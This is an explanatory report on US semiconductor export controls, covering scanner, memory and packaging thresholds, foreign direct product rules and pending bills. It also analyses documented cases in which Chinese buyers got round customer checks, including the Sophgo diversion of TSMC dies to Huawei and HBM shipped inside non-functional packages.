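Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. An immersion scanner, which prints through a film of water, uses 193-nanometre light and has an aperture of about 1.35. Its result is 36 nanometres, which is within the 45-nanometre limit. A scanner that uses the same light without water has an aperture of at most about 0.93. Its result is 52 nanometres, so neither entry covers it.

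BIS then looks at overlay, the error in aligning a new pattern with the one beneath it. Plants that lack the best scanners can print a fine layer in several exposures, a method called multipatterning, but only if the exposures line up. An immersion scanner with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less falls under 3B001, and one between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres falls under 3B993. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, always fall under 3B001 because their wavelength is far shorter than 193 nanometres.

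The Bureau of Industry and Security drew similar pairs of limits for other steps:

| Step | Licence for any buyer in Macau or D:5 | Licence depends on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Imprint lithography (stamping a pattern) | Overlay better than 1.5 nm | Overlay from 1.5 to 4.0 nm |
| Directional dry etching | Pulsed power, gas valves faster than 300 milliseconds, at least 20 temperature zones | Pulsed power, valves faster than 500 milliseconds, at least 10 zones |
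| Insulator for DRAM capacitors | Dielectric constant above 40, in holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide | Dielectric constant above 35, in holes more than 50 times as deep as wide |
| Inspection and measurement | Inspection of EUV masks | Detection of defects of 21 nm or less on patterned 300 mm wafers |

BIS also restricted ways of improving machines already in China. Entry 3B993 also covers products that raise the hourly output of a listed immersion scanner by more than 1 percent. A matching software entry covers computational lithography software, which adjusts a mask to offset distortions in printing. BIS noted that such software could let older scanners print features smaller than 40 nanometres.

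In another change, BIS confirmed that a software key, the code that activates a program or renews a subscription, needs the same licence as the program it unlocks. So if BIS adds a chip designer to the Entity List, its software vendor needs a licence to send the next renewal key, even if the vendor sold the program lawfully years before.

### What counts as an advanced-node chip

The end-use clause depends on what the plant makes. BIS calls the chips of concern "advanced-node integrated circuits" and defines them separately for three products:

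- Logic chips qualify at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors at any node.
- NAND flash memory, the kind used for storage, qualifies at 128 layers or more.
- DRAM, the working memory from which HBM is built, qualifies by the size of its cells or by how much data it holds per square millimetre.

Until December 2024, the test for DRAM was a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated lines) of 18 nanometres or less. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that a plant could increase memory density substantially without reducing the half-pitch to 18 nanometres, by arranging the cells more compactly or stacking the dies. The bureau therefore replaced the test with a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Six weeks later it tightened these limits to 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits per square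 millimetre, and added any die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked dies.

Density is capacity divided by the footprint of the stack or package. A stack that holds 16 gigabytes (128 gigabits) on 100 square millimetres has a density of 1.28 gigabits per square millimetre, far above either limit. In the December rule, BIS described the calculation in gigabytes but set the limit in gigabits. Anyone who did not convert would get 0.16 and wrongly conclude that the stack was not advanced. BIS had said it wanted the definition to capture HBM, so the calculation only makes sense if capacity is converted to gigabits.

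The end-use clause is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *“Supercomputer,” “Advanced-Node Integrated Circuits,” and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment End Use Controls*. If an exporter knows that a plant in Macau or a D:5 country produces advanced-node chips, it needs a licence for every item under US jurisdiction that will be used in chip production there. If it does not know how advanced the plant's chips are, it needs a licence only for equipment, materials, software and technology in Category 3, the electronics section of the control list, which includes etchers but not ordinary screws. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications for Chinese-owned plants and approve those for plants whose owners are headquartered in the United States or a country in group A:5 or A:6.

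Whether the controls apply can depend on whether two production lines belong to the same plant. BIS treats each building as a separate facility, but if wafers can move between connected buildings, advanced chip production in one is a red flag for the other. The exporter must then get an advisory opinion from BIS or treat both buildings as making advanced chips. An order for a machine designed for advanced chips is also a red flag if the plant supposedly makes only older ones.

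BIS's License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility lets exporters send less sensitive equipment to certain Entity List plants that don't make advanced-node chips. The exporter must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the plant has not switched to advanced production. Only one organisation was eligible when the exception took effect.

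### How BIS measures high-bandwidth memory

Before December 2024, BIS controlled HBM only as part of a finished processor. China's own AI processors relied on imported stacks, and BIS wanted to slow their production. It created a new classification, 3A090.c, based on how much data a stack can move for its size:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (gigabytes per second) ÷ area (square millimetres)

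Entry 3A090.c covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, a generation common in AI processors, has 1,024 data lines that each carry 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of 819 gigabytes per second (1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8). If the stack covers 100 square millimetres, its density is 8.2, about four times the limit. An older HBM2 stack of the same size, at 2 gigabits per second per line, carries 256 gigabytes per second and is also over the limit, at 2.6. An ordinary computer memory chip of that size with 16 lines would reach only 0.13, even at HBM3's speed per line.

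The Bureau of Industry and Security stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit on memory bandwidth density. It chose density because designers could get around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more stacks, each smaller and slower, at little extra cost. The control also covers memory that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard, so a supplier can't sell to Chinese buyers by changing the format while keeping the same bandwidth density.

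The classification covers HBM sold separately, including a stack on its own control die. Once a packager joins HBM to a processor, the exporter classifies the whole package by its computing performance, under 3A090.a or 3A090.b. A package below the thresholds in those entries can contain HBM without needing an HBM licence.

Exporters need a licence to send HBM to Macau or a D:5 country, or to a company headquartered in one of them, wherever it operates. BIS presumes it will refuse the application unless the recipient in China belongs to a company headquartered elsewhere. License Exception HBM covers packaging work, but only for memory with a density below 3.3, so the HBM2 stack in the example could qualify but the HBM3 stack could not.

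The exception works much like a customer check. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or an A:5 country, with no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer of the finished package must buy the memory directly from the seller, not through a distributor, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site. If a US or allied company runs the site, it must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the result to the designer. Any other site must return the packages to the seller, who counts the stacks inside. If a seller sends 10,000 stacks and more than 100 are missing, it must resolve the discrepancy before it ships anything else to that site or designer. It has 60 days to resolve the discrepancy or report it to BIS. The finished package must normally stay below the 3A090 thresholds.

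### Machines made outside the United States

Much of the equipment that Chinese plants buy comes from Japan and the Netherlands. The Covington lawyers told the ESD Alliance that a foreign-made item normally falls under the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned countries. Many foreign machines contain less US content than that. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign-made machines that depended on US technology.

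BIS responded with two foreign direct product rules. One covers the machines in 3B001 that need a licence for any buyer in Macau or a D:5 country. The other covers a much wider range of equipment, including ordinary assembly and test machines, when it is going to an organisation with a footnote 5 designation on the Entity List. Of the 16 organisations that received this designation in December 2024, nine were new to the list, according to Morgan Lewis.

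Under both rules, a machine is subject to US law if it contains even one chip from a plant that uses certain US-derived tools. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that such tools are widely used, so it treats any chip in a machine as a red flag that the rules apply. Almost every modern chipmaking machine contains a chip. BIS also abolished the 25 percent allowance for these machines if they contain a US-origin chip of a listed type.

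However, allied governments still control much of the licensing. BIS exempted exporters from the rule on 3B001 machines if they are located in a listed country, such as Japan or the Netherlands, or in any country that adopts equivalent controls. The exemption does not cover exporters whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not on the list.

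For footnote 5 buyers the outcome depends on the machine, the exporter's headquarters and the place of shipment. A die bonder is an assembly machine in 3B991, a low-level entry, while a less advanced immersion scanner or wafer inspection machine is in 3B993. Under the December 2024 text, the results for foreign-made machines are:

| Exporter's headquarters | Ships from | US licence for a die bonder? | US licence for a 3B993 machine? |
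|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan | No | No |
| Netherlands | Malaysia | No | Yes |
| South Korea | South Korea | No | Yes, unless Seoul has equivalent controls |
| Singapore | Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | Taiwan | Yes | Yes |

Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands followed in September with controls on advanced immersion scanners and some deposition machines. A year later, it took over from the United States the licensing of two older immersion scanner models. These are national measures. The older multilateral system, the Wassenaar Arrangement, makes decisions by consensus among its 42 members, which include Russia.

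In September 2024 the United States and several partners adopted matching national controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), introduced a worldwide licence requirement for a few items. One is an etcher that removes silicon-germanium while leaving silicon in place, a step in building gate-all-around transistors. An exception covers shipments to countries with equivalent controls.

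BIS also restricts US citizens, residents and companies, who may need a licence to ship, install or service a foreign machine even when the machine itself is outside US jurisdiction. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, this applies to machines that meet the main 3B001 parameters and are going to Macau or a D:5 country, regardless of the buyer or use. The rule now includes entry 3B001.f.6, which was not in the December 2024 text. Other clauses cover support for plants that make advanced-node chips, or whose technology level the person does not know. Clerical work such as arranging a shipment or preparing financial documents is exempt, according to an article in the National Law Review. Since October 2023, BIS has also exempted Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or allied countries, so the limits most affect Americans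 employed by Chinese companies.

### Which packaging tools need a licence

Under the end-use clause for advanced plants, the Bureau of Industry and Security does not count assembly, test or packaging as "production" if the work does not change the chip's technology level. A US company can therefore sell unlisted packaging equipment to a Chinese packager that puts finished dies into packages, as long as no other restriction applies to the buyer.

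The rules are less clear when packaging creates the advanced product. BIS measures DRAM density across a whole stack, so a packager that stacks ordinary memory dies could produce something that meets the advanced-node definition. On a natural reading, stacking then changes the technology level and the exclusion no longer applies. BIS invites unsure exporters to ask for an advisory opinion.

The listed items are easier to identify because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the full technical text. "AT only" in the table means that BIS controls the item only for anti-terrorism reasons. That control requires a licence for exports to a handful of countries, but not to China.

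| Tool | Leading suppliers | US entry | Licence for any buyer in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through-silicon-via etcher | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), SPTS (UK, owned by KLA of the US) | 3B001.c.3 and c.4 | Yes, if it meets the parameters |
| Wafer thinning and separation | Disco (Japan) | 3B991.b.1.k | No, AT only |
| Thermocompression bonder | Hanmi (South Korea), ASMPT (Singapore) | 3B991.b.3, if it fits | No, AT only |
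| Hybrid bonder | Besi (Netherlands), EV Group (Austria) | 3B991.b.3, if it fits | No, AT only |
| Interposer lithography | Canon (Japan) | 3B991.b.2.f | No, AT only |
| Logic chip tester | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (US) | 3B992.b.4 | No, AT only |
| Design software for multi-die packages | Cadence and Synopsys (US), Siemens (Germany) | 3D992.b | Yes, if it meets the parameters |

A through-silicon via starts as a narrow hole etched deep into the wafer, which the packager later fills with metal. The BIS entry for this step covers an etcher only if it meets all three conditions: it removes silicon at more than 7 micrometres per minute, its etch depth varies by no more than 2 percent across the wafer, and it makes holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. A hole 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep just meets the last condition, and etching it at 7 micrometres per minute would take about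 seven minutes. BIS included speed and evenness because high-volume production depends on them, so it accepted that a laboratory could still make vias with a slower machine.

The packager must then thin the back of the wafer until the vias show. BIS lists etchers for this step if they can detect when they reach the vias and compensate for uneven grinding. When the end-use clause doesn't apply, BIS reviews applications for via etchers case by case, which gives a buyer in China a better chance of approval than a presumption of denial would.

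Bonders are the most important gap in the controls. A thermocompression bonder joins dies by pressing and heating tiny solder bumps, and memory makers use it to build HBM stacks. A hybrid bonder joins copper pads directly, without solder, which allows many more connections in the same area. The closest US entry covers die bonders "specially designed" for "hybrid integrated circuits" with a placement accuracy finer than 10 micrometres and a stage that moves more than 37.5 millimetres in each direction. Here "hybrid" is an old term for a circuit that combines several components and is unrelated to hybrid bonding. A neighbouring entry covers machines that make multiple bonds in one operation, such as tape bonders. Either entry could cover a modern bonder, depending on its design, but both are controlled only for anti-terrorism (AT) reasons.

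The main US restriction on bonders therefore targets particular buyers. BIS requires a licence to send a US-made bonder to most organisations on the Entity List, and the rule for footnote 5 buyers covers some foreign-made bonders. As the table of exporters shows, the footnote 5 rule does not cover a South Korean company shipping from South Korea or a Dutch company shipping from Malaysia. Hanmi fits the first description, and Besi, which has a large factory in Malaysia, fits the second. South Korea and the Netherlands could still require their own licences.

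BIS is stricter about helping China make bonders than about selling it finished ones. Under the end-use rule, an exporter needs a licence to send any item on the control list to China to develop or produce equipment in 3B991 or 3B992, which includes bonders and testers. In December 2024 BIS dropped wording that had limited a related note to front-end equipment, because it feared that buyers would claim to be making packaging tools and then divert the parts to wafer tools in the same entries. A US company can therefore need a licence to sell a motor controller on the control list to a Chinese bonder manufacturer, but not to sell a complete bonder to an unlisted Chinese packager.

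That rule could have disrupted foreign toolmakers that buy components from factories in China. A temporary general licence lets companies headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country keep having less sensitive parts made in China. Under the December 2024 text, the licence expires on 31 December 2026.

The lithography machines used to make interposers print features far too coarse to be caught by the limits for wafer scanners. They commonly use light with a wavelength of 365 nanometres. Even with an aperture of 0.5, such a machine would have a calculated feature size of about 180 nanometres, four times the limit. It does fall under 3B991, a low-level entry that covers any machine for exposing wafers that uses light with a wavelength below 400 nanometres.

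The entry for testers excludes equipment specially designed for testing memory, which leaves a gap for HBM. It otherwise covers machines that test chips at a rate above 20 megahertz, which any modern logic tester exceeds. Wafer probers, which hold the electrical contacts against the dies, have a separate entry without that exclusion, so a memory maker's prober can be on the list while the tester connected to it is not.

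The software control, 3D992, covers programs for designing packages with several dies if they handle floor planning, meaning the layout of the dies, and also let engineers design or simulate the dies and the package together. The Covington lawyers described it slightly more broadly to the ESD Alliance, as covering design programs for packages with several dies.

### Packaging materials

Ibiden and Shinko of Japan, Unimicron of Taiwan and AT&S of Austria are among the leading makers of the organic substrates used under AI processors. They build the substrate's fine layers with an insulating film, and the Japanese food company Ajinomoto supplies nearly all of the film for high-end processors. Packagers also use photosensitive polyimide, a liquid insulator patterned with light, to form wiring layers on the package. Asahi Kasei, Toray and Fujifilm of Japan are major suppliers of it.

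The December 2024 rule added no entry for any of these materials, and its two foreign direct product rules apply only to equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule for footnote 5 buyers does not apply to foreign-made products outside the listed Category 3 equipment entries. Neither rule therefore covers build-up film made in Japan with little US content, even if it is going to a listed Chinese chipmaker.

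Materials from the United States are always under US jurisdiction. The exporter needs a licence to send them to most Entity List organisations, or to an advanced-node plant for use in chip production, though the packaging exclusion may apply at the plant. Exporters of polyimide also need to check the US list's entries for high-performance plastics, which have long covered some aromatic polyimides based on their heat resistance and form. Whether these entries cover a particular packaging resin depends on its chemistry, so a resin that is absent from the chip entries may still need a licence.

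Allied law is broadly similar. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean lists are based on the Wassenaar list, and Taiwan largely follows it. The semiconductor part of the Wassenaar list has no entry specifically for die bonders, organic substrates or build-up film. Japan's 2023 additions covered cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection, and the Dutch ones covered lithography and deposition. All four governments can add national controls and can require licences for unlisted goods in some military cases, so an exporter in Seoul or Taipei has to check the current national rules as well as the shared list.

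### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to close the gap in controls on packaging tools. The STRIDE Act would explicitly cover "assembly and packaging tools", according to Legis1, a service that tracks legislation and lobbying. That could include the bonders and testers that BIS has left under anti-terrorism controls. The Chip EQUIP Act, which Legis1 also describes, would restrict purchases rather than exports. It would stop companies that receive subsidies for US chip plants under the 2022 CHIPS Act from buying equipment from foreign entities of concern.

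The same account wrongly says that the Trump administration rescinded the December 2024 controls in May 2025. The announcement that May concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, as the Covington lawyers' timeline for the ESD Alliance shows. The 3B001 controls remained in force, and the current regulation on US persons still refers to them.

The MATCH Act would push allied governments, such as those of the Netherlands and Japan, to bring their equipment controls into line with US ones. This would matter most for machines that BIS now exempts because they come from either of those countries. According to the industry association SEMI's presentation to the ESD Alliance, the administration's AI Action Plan also calls for more coordination with allies and for controls on subsystems, the major components inside chipmaking machines.

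On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 22 bills, many of them unanimously, in a session on export controls. Committee approval does not change the law, and SEMI described the annual defence bill as the proven way to pass such measures. In June 2026 the armed services committees were working on the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, and SEMI told the ESD Alliance that the bill might include some export-control measures.

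## How have buyers got past customer checks?

The best-documented failure of a customer check involves Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that misled TSMC. In 2023 and 2024 Sophgo ordered dies from TSMC that ended up in Huawei's AI processors, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020. There is weaker evidence for a second reported case, in which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reached China inside simple packages. Every company in that supply chain may have followed the letter of the rules.

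### What Sophgo ordered and what TSMC could see

The chip designer Sophgo could place orders with TSMC, although Huawei could not. Sophgo was an ally of Bitmain, a supplier of cryptocurrency-mining hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. This connection gave Sophgo plausible reasons to order advanced chips in bulk.

The House Select Committee on China (2026) said that Sophgo bought roughly $500 million worth of wafers, ordering them "as if they were their own products", and then diverted them to Huawei. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, made the allegation in a letter to BIS on 6 August 2026. The committee called Sophgo a front company for Huawei but set out no ownership link between the two. Sophgo denied in October 2024 that it had any business relationship with Huawei.

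TSMC knew who its customer was and which manufacturing process the dies used, and it could measure their area. It also held the design data, though its contract may have barred it from analysing them. But a foundry that ships bare dies does not see which memory the packager puts beside them or who buys the finished processor, so it depends largely on what the customer says about both.

In a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025), Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said that the design was for AI applications, so TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion to Huawei. If the dies were above BIS's performance thresholds, TSMC needed a licence even if Sophgo had meant to keep them all. The orders therefore got past a check on the chip as well as a check on the end user.

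BIS's guidance at the time, Red Flag 19, was of limited help because a foundry making only the bare die could not confirm how many transistors the finished product would have, or whether it would contain HBM, without asking the customer or the packager.

### How the diversion came to light

In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found the TSMC die in a processor. Heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that the processor came from an Atlas 300T A2, one of Huawei's accelerator cards. Two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters that the die in the processor, an Ascend 910B, matched the one TSMC had made for Sophgo.

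The teardown is strong evidence of where the silicon came from, and another laboratory with the same card could check it, but it cannot show who placed the order. The public case for Sophgo's role relies on anonymous sources, though the reactions of TSMC and the US government support it. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the finding, and in November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI.

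The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, the same month it issued the due-diligence rule. The rule applied to every foundry and packager under US jurisdiction, while the November order had applied only to TSMC. If BIS had exempted an item in the previous twelve months from a licence requirement imposed by individual notice, such as the November order, the item stayed exempt under the new rule.

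TSMC told Reuters that it was cooperating with the Commerce Department and had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. That is consistent with the teardown if TSMC meant only direct sales.

### How many dies, and how large a penalty?

Heim estimated that TSMC made nearly three million chips to the design Sophgo ordered, and that Huawei probably received them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put Huawei's total at more than 2.9 million dies. Huawei's larger processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two such dies, so 2.9 million would make about 1.45 million processors if none failed in packaging. Both figures are outside estimates, and though they agree closely, the researchers may not have reached them independently.

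The $500 million figure in the congressional letter also rests on narrow evidence. The committee's footnote cites another SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). A news report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki attributes the figure to Dylan Patel, an author of both articles. If the two estimates are right, Sophgo paid about $170 per die.

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules, which for $500 million of wafers would be $1 billion. Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of "$1 billion or more". That figure is probably roughly the legal maximum, and a settlement could be much smaller. In 2023 BIS settled with the disk-drive maker Seagate for $300 million over more than $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei.

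BIS usually opens such a case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations, their value and the formula for the penalty. The company then has 30 days to respond. In April 2025, Reuters reported that the government had taken no public action against TSMC. In August 2026, the House Select Committee on China still called the penalty "potential" and mentioned neither a charging letter nor a settlement, so the case appears to have been unresolved 22 months after the teardown.

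Moolenaar also writes in his letter that TSMC has cut ties with other firms "over similar concerns". He doesn't name them or say whether TSMC found more diverted dies or became more cautious.

### Memory inside simple packages

Huawei also needed memory for its processors. The Ascend 910C uses HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory that BIS has nonetheless controlled since December 2024. At 3.2 gigabits per second on each of its 1,024 data lines, an HBM2E stack carries about 410 gigabytes per second. If the stack covers 100 square millimetres, its bandwidth density is 4.1 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, about twice the limit in 3A090.c and too high for License Exception HBM. Exporting such stacks to China on their own therefore requires a licence.

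In April 2025, Patel, Nishball and Xie reported one way the memory was still reaching China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* summarises the chain. Samsung made the stacks, and the distributor CoAsia Electronics shipped them to Faraday Technology, which designs chips for other companies. Faraday worked with the packager SPIL, which assembled the stacks beside low-performance 16-nanometre logic dies. Faraday then shipped the packages to China, where the buyers could recover the memory, according to a passage of the SemiAnalysis article reproduced in SemiWiki's *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*. In their September article, Patel and colleagues described the chips in these packages as non-functional.

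If the account is right, the route worked because the exporter classifies a finished package by its computing performance, and a weak processor falls below the thresholds regardless of the memory packaged with it. The HBM control also did not require a licence to send the stacks to Taiwan, where Faraday and SPIL are based, so the duty to account for missing stacks under License Exception HBM did not apply.

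SemiAnalysis called the shipments "technically allowed". That was an analyst's reading, not a BIS ruling. The treatment of packages makes sense only if the customer wants a processor. If the logic die did nothing useful and the exporter knew the buyer wanted the memory, BIS could argue that the exporter had sold HBM without a licence.

The evidence is much weaker than in the Sophgo case. The account names companies and describes the product, but it comes from one research firm, and Tom's Hardware and SemiWiki repeat it without adding independent evidence. Patel and colleagues say they disclosed the scheme privately in late January 2025 and published it later. They believe it has since stopped, because revenue figures returned to normal. Unusual revenue can show that a company sold more than before, but not what its customers did with the goods.

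South Korean companies said they complied with US export rules and no longer supplied Huawei with restricted components, according to the report on SemiWiki. This general statement covers their own sales, but not what happened to memory after a distributor bought it.

SemiAnalysis's own figures imply an upper limit on how much memory China obtained by this route. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, most of them in the weeks before the control took full effect. That leaves 1.6 million stacks for all other suppliers and shipping methods. If Samsung's direct total includes none of the packaged memory, this route supplied at most 1.6 million stacks, enough for about 200,000 Ascend 910C processors at eight stacks each.

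### False statements about performance

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the due-diligence rule, it described several ways a customer check can fail. The most basic is a false datasheet. BIS concluded that foundries and packagers could no longer settle a chip's classification "by solely relying on the attestation of the end user". It now accepts performance figures only from approved or authorised designers.

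BIS ended reliance on customers' specifications for most untrusted designers in January 2025, and it still accepts specifications from designers it trusts. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) instead presents the end of this reliance as an effect of the November 2026 rule.

That trust is the main remaining weakness. Several US agencies vet approved designers, but not authorised ones. If an authorised designer gives a false figure, the transistor limit does not apply. BIS then has to rely on the foundry's vetting form and quarterly reports, so the foundry again has to notice the lie.

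### Front companies

Under the present rules, TSMC could not legally fill the same orders for Sophgo without a licence. The January 2025 text would still have allowed TSMC or an approved packager to clear a small enough chip for Sophgo, but the November 2026 rule removed that option too.

Moolenaar's letter links the Sophgo diversion to exports to designers outside China, but Reuters describes Sophgo as based in China. The difference matters because BIS required licences for Chinese customers throughout, while the legal doubt that arose after the AI Diffusion Rule was abandoned in May 2025 mainly concerned designers in third countries, where a Chinese buyer would be harder to recognise.

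Even the rules on openly Chinese-owned subsidiaries were in some doubt until BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in which Chinese firms may have bought NVIDIA's Blackwell processors without licences, but notes that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap ever existed. That dispute was about finished processors. For foundries, the guidance settles what to do once they find that a customer has a Chinese parent, but it doesn't settle how they should find this out.

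In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this partly by closing the transistor-count routes to untrusted designers from countries where AI chips need a licence. It also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face US import restrictions or new licence requirements, and that foreigners who take part could be added to the Entity List.

A front company in Taiwan, Japan or Germany can still use all the routes if it hides its ownership. Ownership checks cannot catch an independent company that agrees to resell its chips, because it could truthfully answer "no" to every question about Chinese shareholders. If Huawei had no stake in Sophgo, as Sophgo's denial implies, an ownership search would not have connected them. The foundry would have had to find the order itself suspicious, for example because the quantity was too large for the customer's known business.

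### Dies that pass alone

The Ascend 910C shows why BIS now counts the transistors in the finished package. The chip contains two dies, so a foundry that assessed only one would have missed half of the chip's logic.

The accuracy of the count depends on the information about the package. A customer could change its plans after the foundry has shipped the dies to an approved packager, and only the packager would be able to notice.

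The transistor limit also applies to each package separately, so a company with enough electricity can make up for weaker processors by connecting more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C processors into one system, which Patel, Nishball and Xie consider a direct competitor to NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72. Tom's Hardware reports that it uses about four times as much power as NVIDIA's system.

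### Confidential designs

Even a foundry that also packages the chip may know little about what the chip can do if its contract bars it from analysing the design file. BIS left these contracts in place but let foundries estimate the transistor count from the die's area, so they can no longer use confidentiality as an excuse for not checking. The estimate tends to be too high, so its errors mostly lead to unnecessary licence applications rather than letting controlled chips through.

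A foundry cannot determine a chip's performance from its transistor count. An unusually efficient chip could exceed the 3A090.a performance threshold with a low transistor count, and a foundry with no other reason for suspicion could then truthfully attest to the count and ship a restricted chip.

### Packagers outside the approved list

A dishonest packager could defeat the foundry's checks by reporting one die per package and assembling two. BIS therefore accepts transistor counts only from packagers on its list, or from a foundry that does the packaging itself.

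An approved or authorised designer can still choose a packager that BIS has not vetted, because the designer's own datasheet overcomes the presumption. This is reasonable for a company like Apple, which has a reputation to lose and a long record with BIS. It is riskier for a little-known authorised designer, because the foundry would be relying on the word of a customer that BIS had not yet approved and a packager that BIS might never have examined.

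The reported HBM shipments point to a different limit. SPIL belongs to ASE Technology Holding, which has been on BIS's list of approved packagers from the start. A 16-nanometre logic die triggers the presumption, so after 31 January 2025 someone had to overcome it before exporting such a package. If ASE's approval extends to SPIL, a truthful attestation would have been enough, because a small logic die has far fewer than 30 billion transistors and BIS leaves the memory out of the count. Approval makes it more likely that a packager will count honestly, but it does not help when the valuable part of the package is the memory.

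The November 2026 rule left the packaging routes open to designers in Taiwan that have no parent company in a restricted place. To stop a similar scheme in Taiwan, BIS would probably have to set a separate limit on memory in low-performance packages or look more closely at why a customer wants them.

### Has anyone got past the rule since January 2025?

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a diversion since January 2025 to a failure of the due-diligence rule. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China wrote that, to its knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. It also asked BIS for a briefing by the end of that month on whether investigators had found any diversion caused by companies not following it.

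In September 2025, Patel and colleagues alleged that Huawei was still using shell companies to have chips made at TSMC. They wrote of "ample evidence" for this, but presented their claims about two specific products as beliefs. The products were the switches that connect the processors in CloudMatrix systems and the Kunpeng 930, a data-centre processor that they placed on TSMC's 5-nanometre process. A teardown could confirm who made the chips, as it did for the Ascend 910B, but not who ordered them or when. Patel and colleagues also believed that Huawei was stockpiling the networking equipment, so some of the chips could predate the rule.

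Even in a confirmed case, the foundry might not have broken the rule. Switches and general-purpose processors are not necessarily AI chips under 3A090.a. Until November 2026, a shell company in Singapore could have had a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors made and packaged through the approved routes, and the foundry could truthfully have attested to the count. Supplying the chip would still have been illegal because Huawei is on the Entity List. The transistor test was designed to identify powerful processors and doesn't help identify the real customer.

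The lack of a public case is also only weak evidence that the rule works. Sophgo's orders began in 2023 and became public in October 2024 because TechInsights took apart a finished Huawei product. With a similar delay, dies ordered through a front company in late 2025 might not turn up in a teardown until 2027. A foundry's reports on its authorised designers go to BIS, so outsiders cannot use them to look for suspicious orders.

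## How have chipmakers worked around equipment and material controls?

Chinese chipmakers have worked around many of the equipment controls through purchases that appear to have been legal. They bought machines before a rule took effect, used companies that BIS had not yet listed, and turned to suppliers in countries with looser rules. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, has the most detailed figures. The committee collected sales data from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, which together have an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world market. In their 2024 financial years, the five companies sold $38 billion of machines and services to China, which was 66 percent more than in 2022 and 39 percent of their combined revenue.

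The committee did not look for illegal sales or accuse any company of making them. Each toolmaker told the committee that its operations complied with export controls or that its procedures were sufficient. The committee used its figures to argue for much broader controls, but outsiders cannot check those figures because most of the underlying documents remain in the committee's files.

### Buying before a rule takes effect

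An equipment control applies to future shipments, so a buyer that expects one has a reason to order early. The trade association SEMI (2024) recorded a steep rise in equipment sales in China in 2023, while world sales slipped. SEMI recorded another steep rise in China in 2024. Spending then levelled off (SEMI, 2026).

| Year | Equipment spending in China | World total | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
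| 2022 | $28.3 billion | $107.6 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | $106.3 billion | 34% |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | $117.1 billion | 42% |
| 2025 | $49.3 billion | $135.1 billion | 36% |

These totals include some Chinese-made machines. Imports fell from 75 percent of equipment sales in China in 2021 to 65 percent in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026). If the 65 percent share applies to SEMI's total, China imported about $32 billion of equipment in 2025.

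Some of the toolmakers told the committee that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, which freed capacity to ship orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. That could explain part of the surge, but backlogs and panic buying eventually end, and spending in China stayed near its peak through 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $10.99 billion, 7 percent more than a year earlier, according to TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*. Chinese companies were probably equipping new plants as well as building up reserves.

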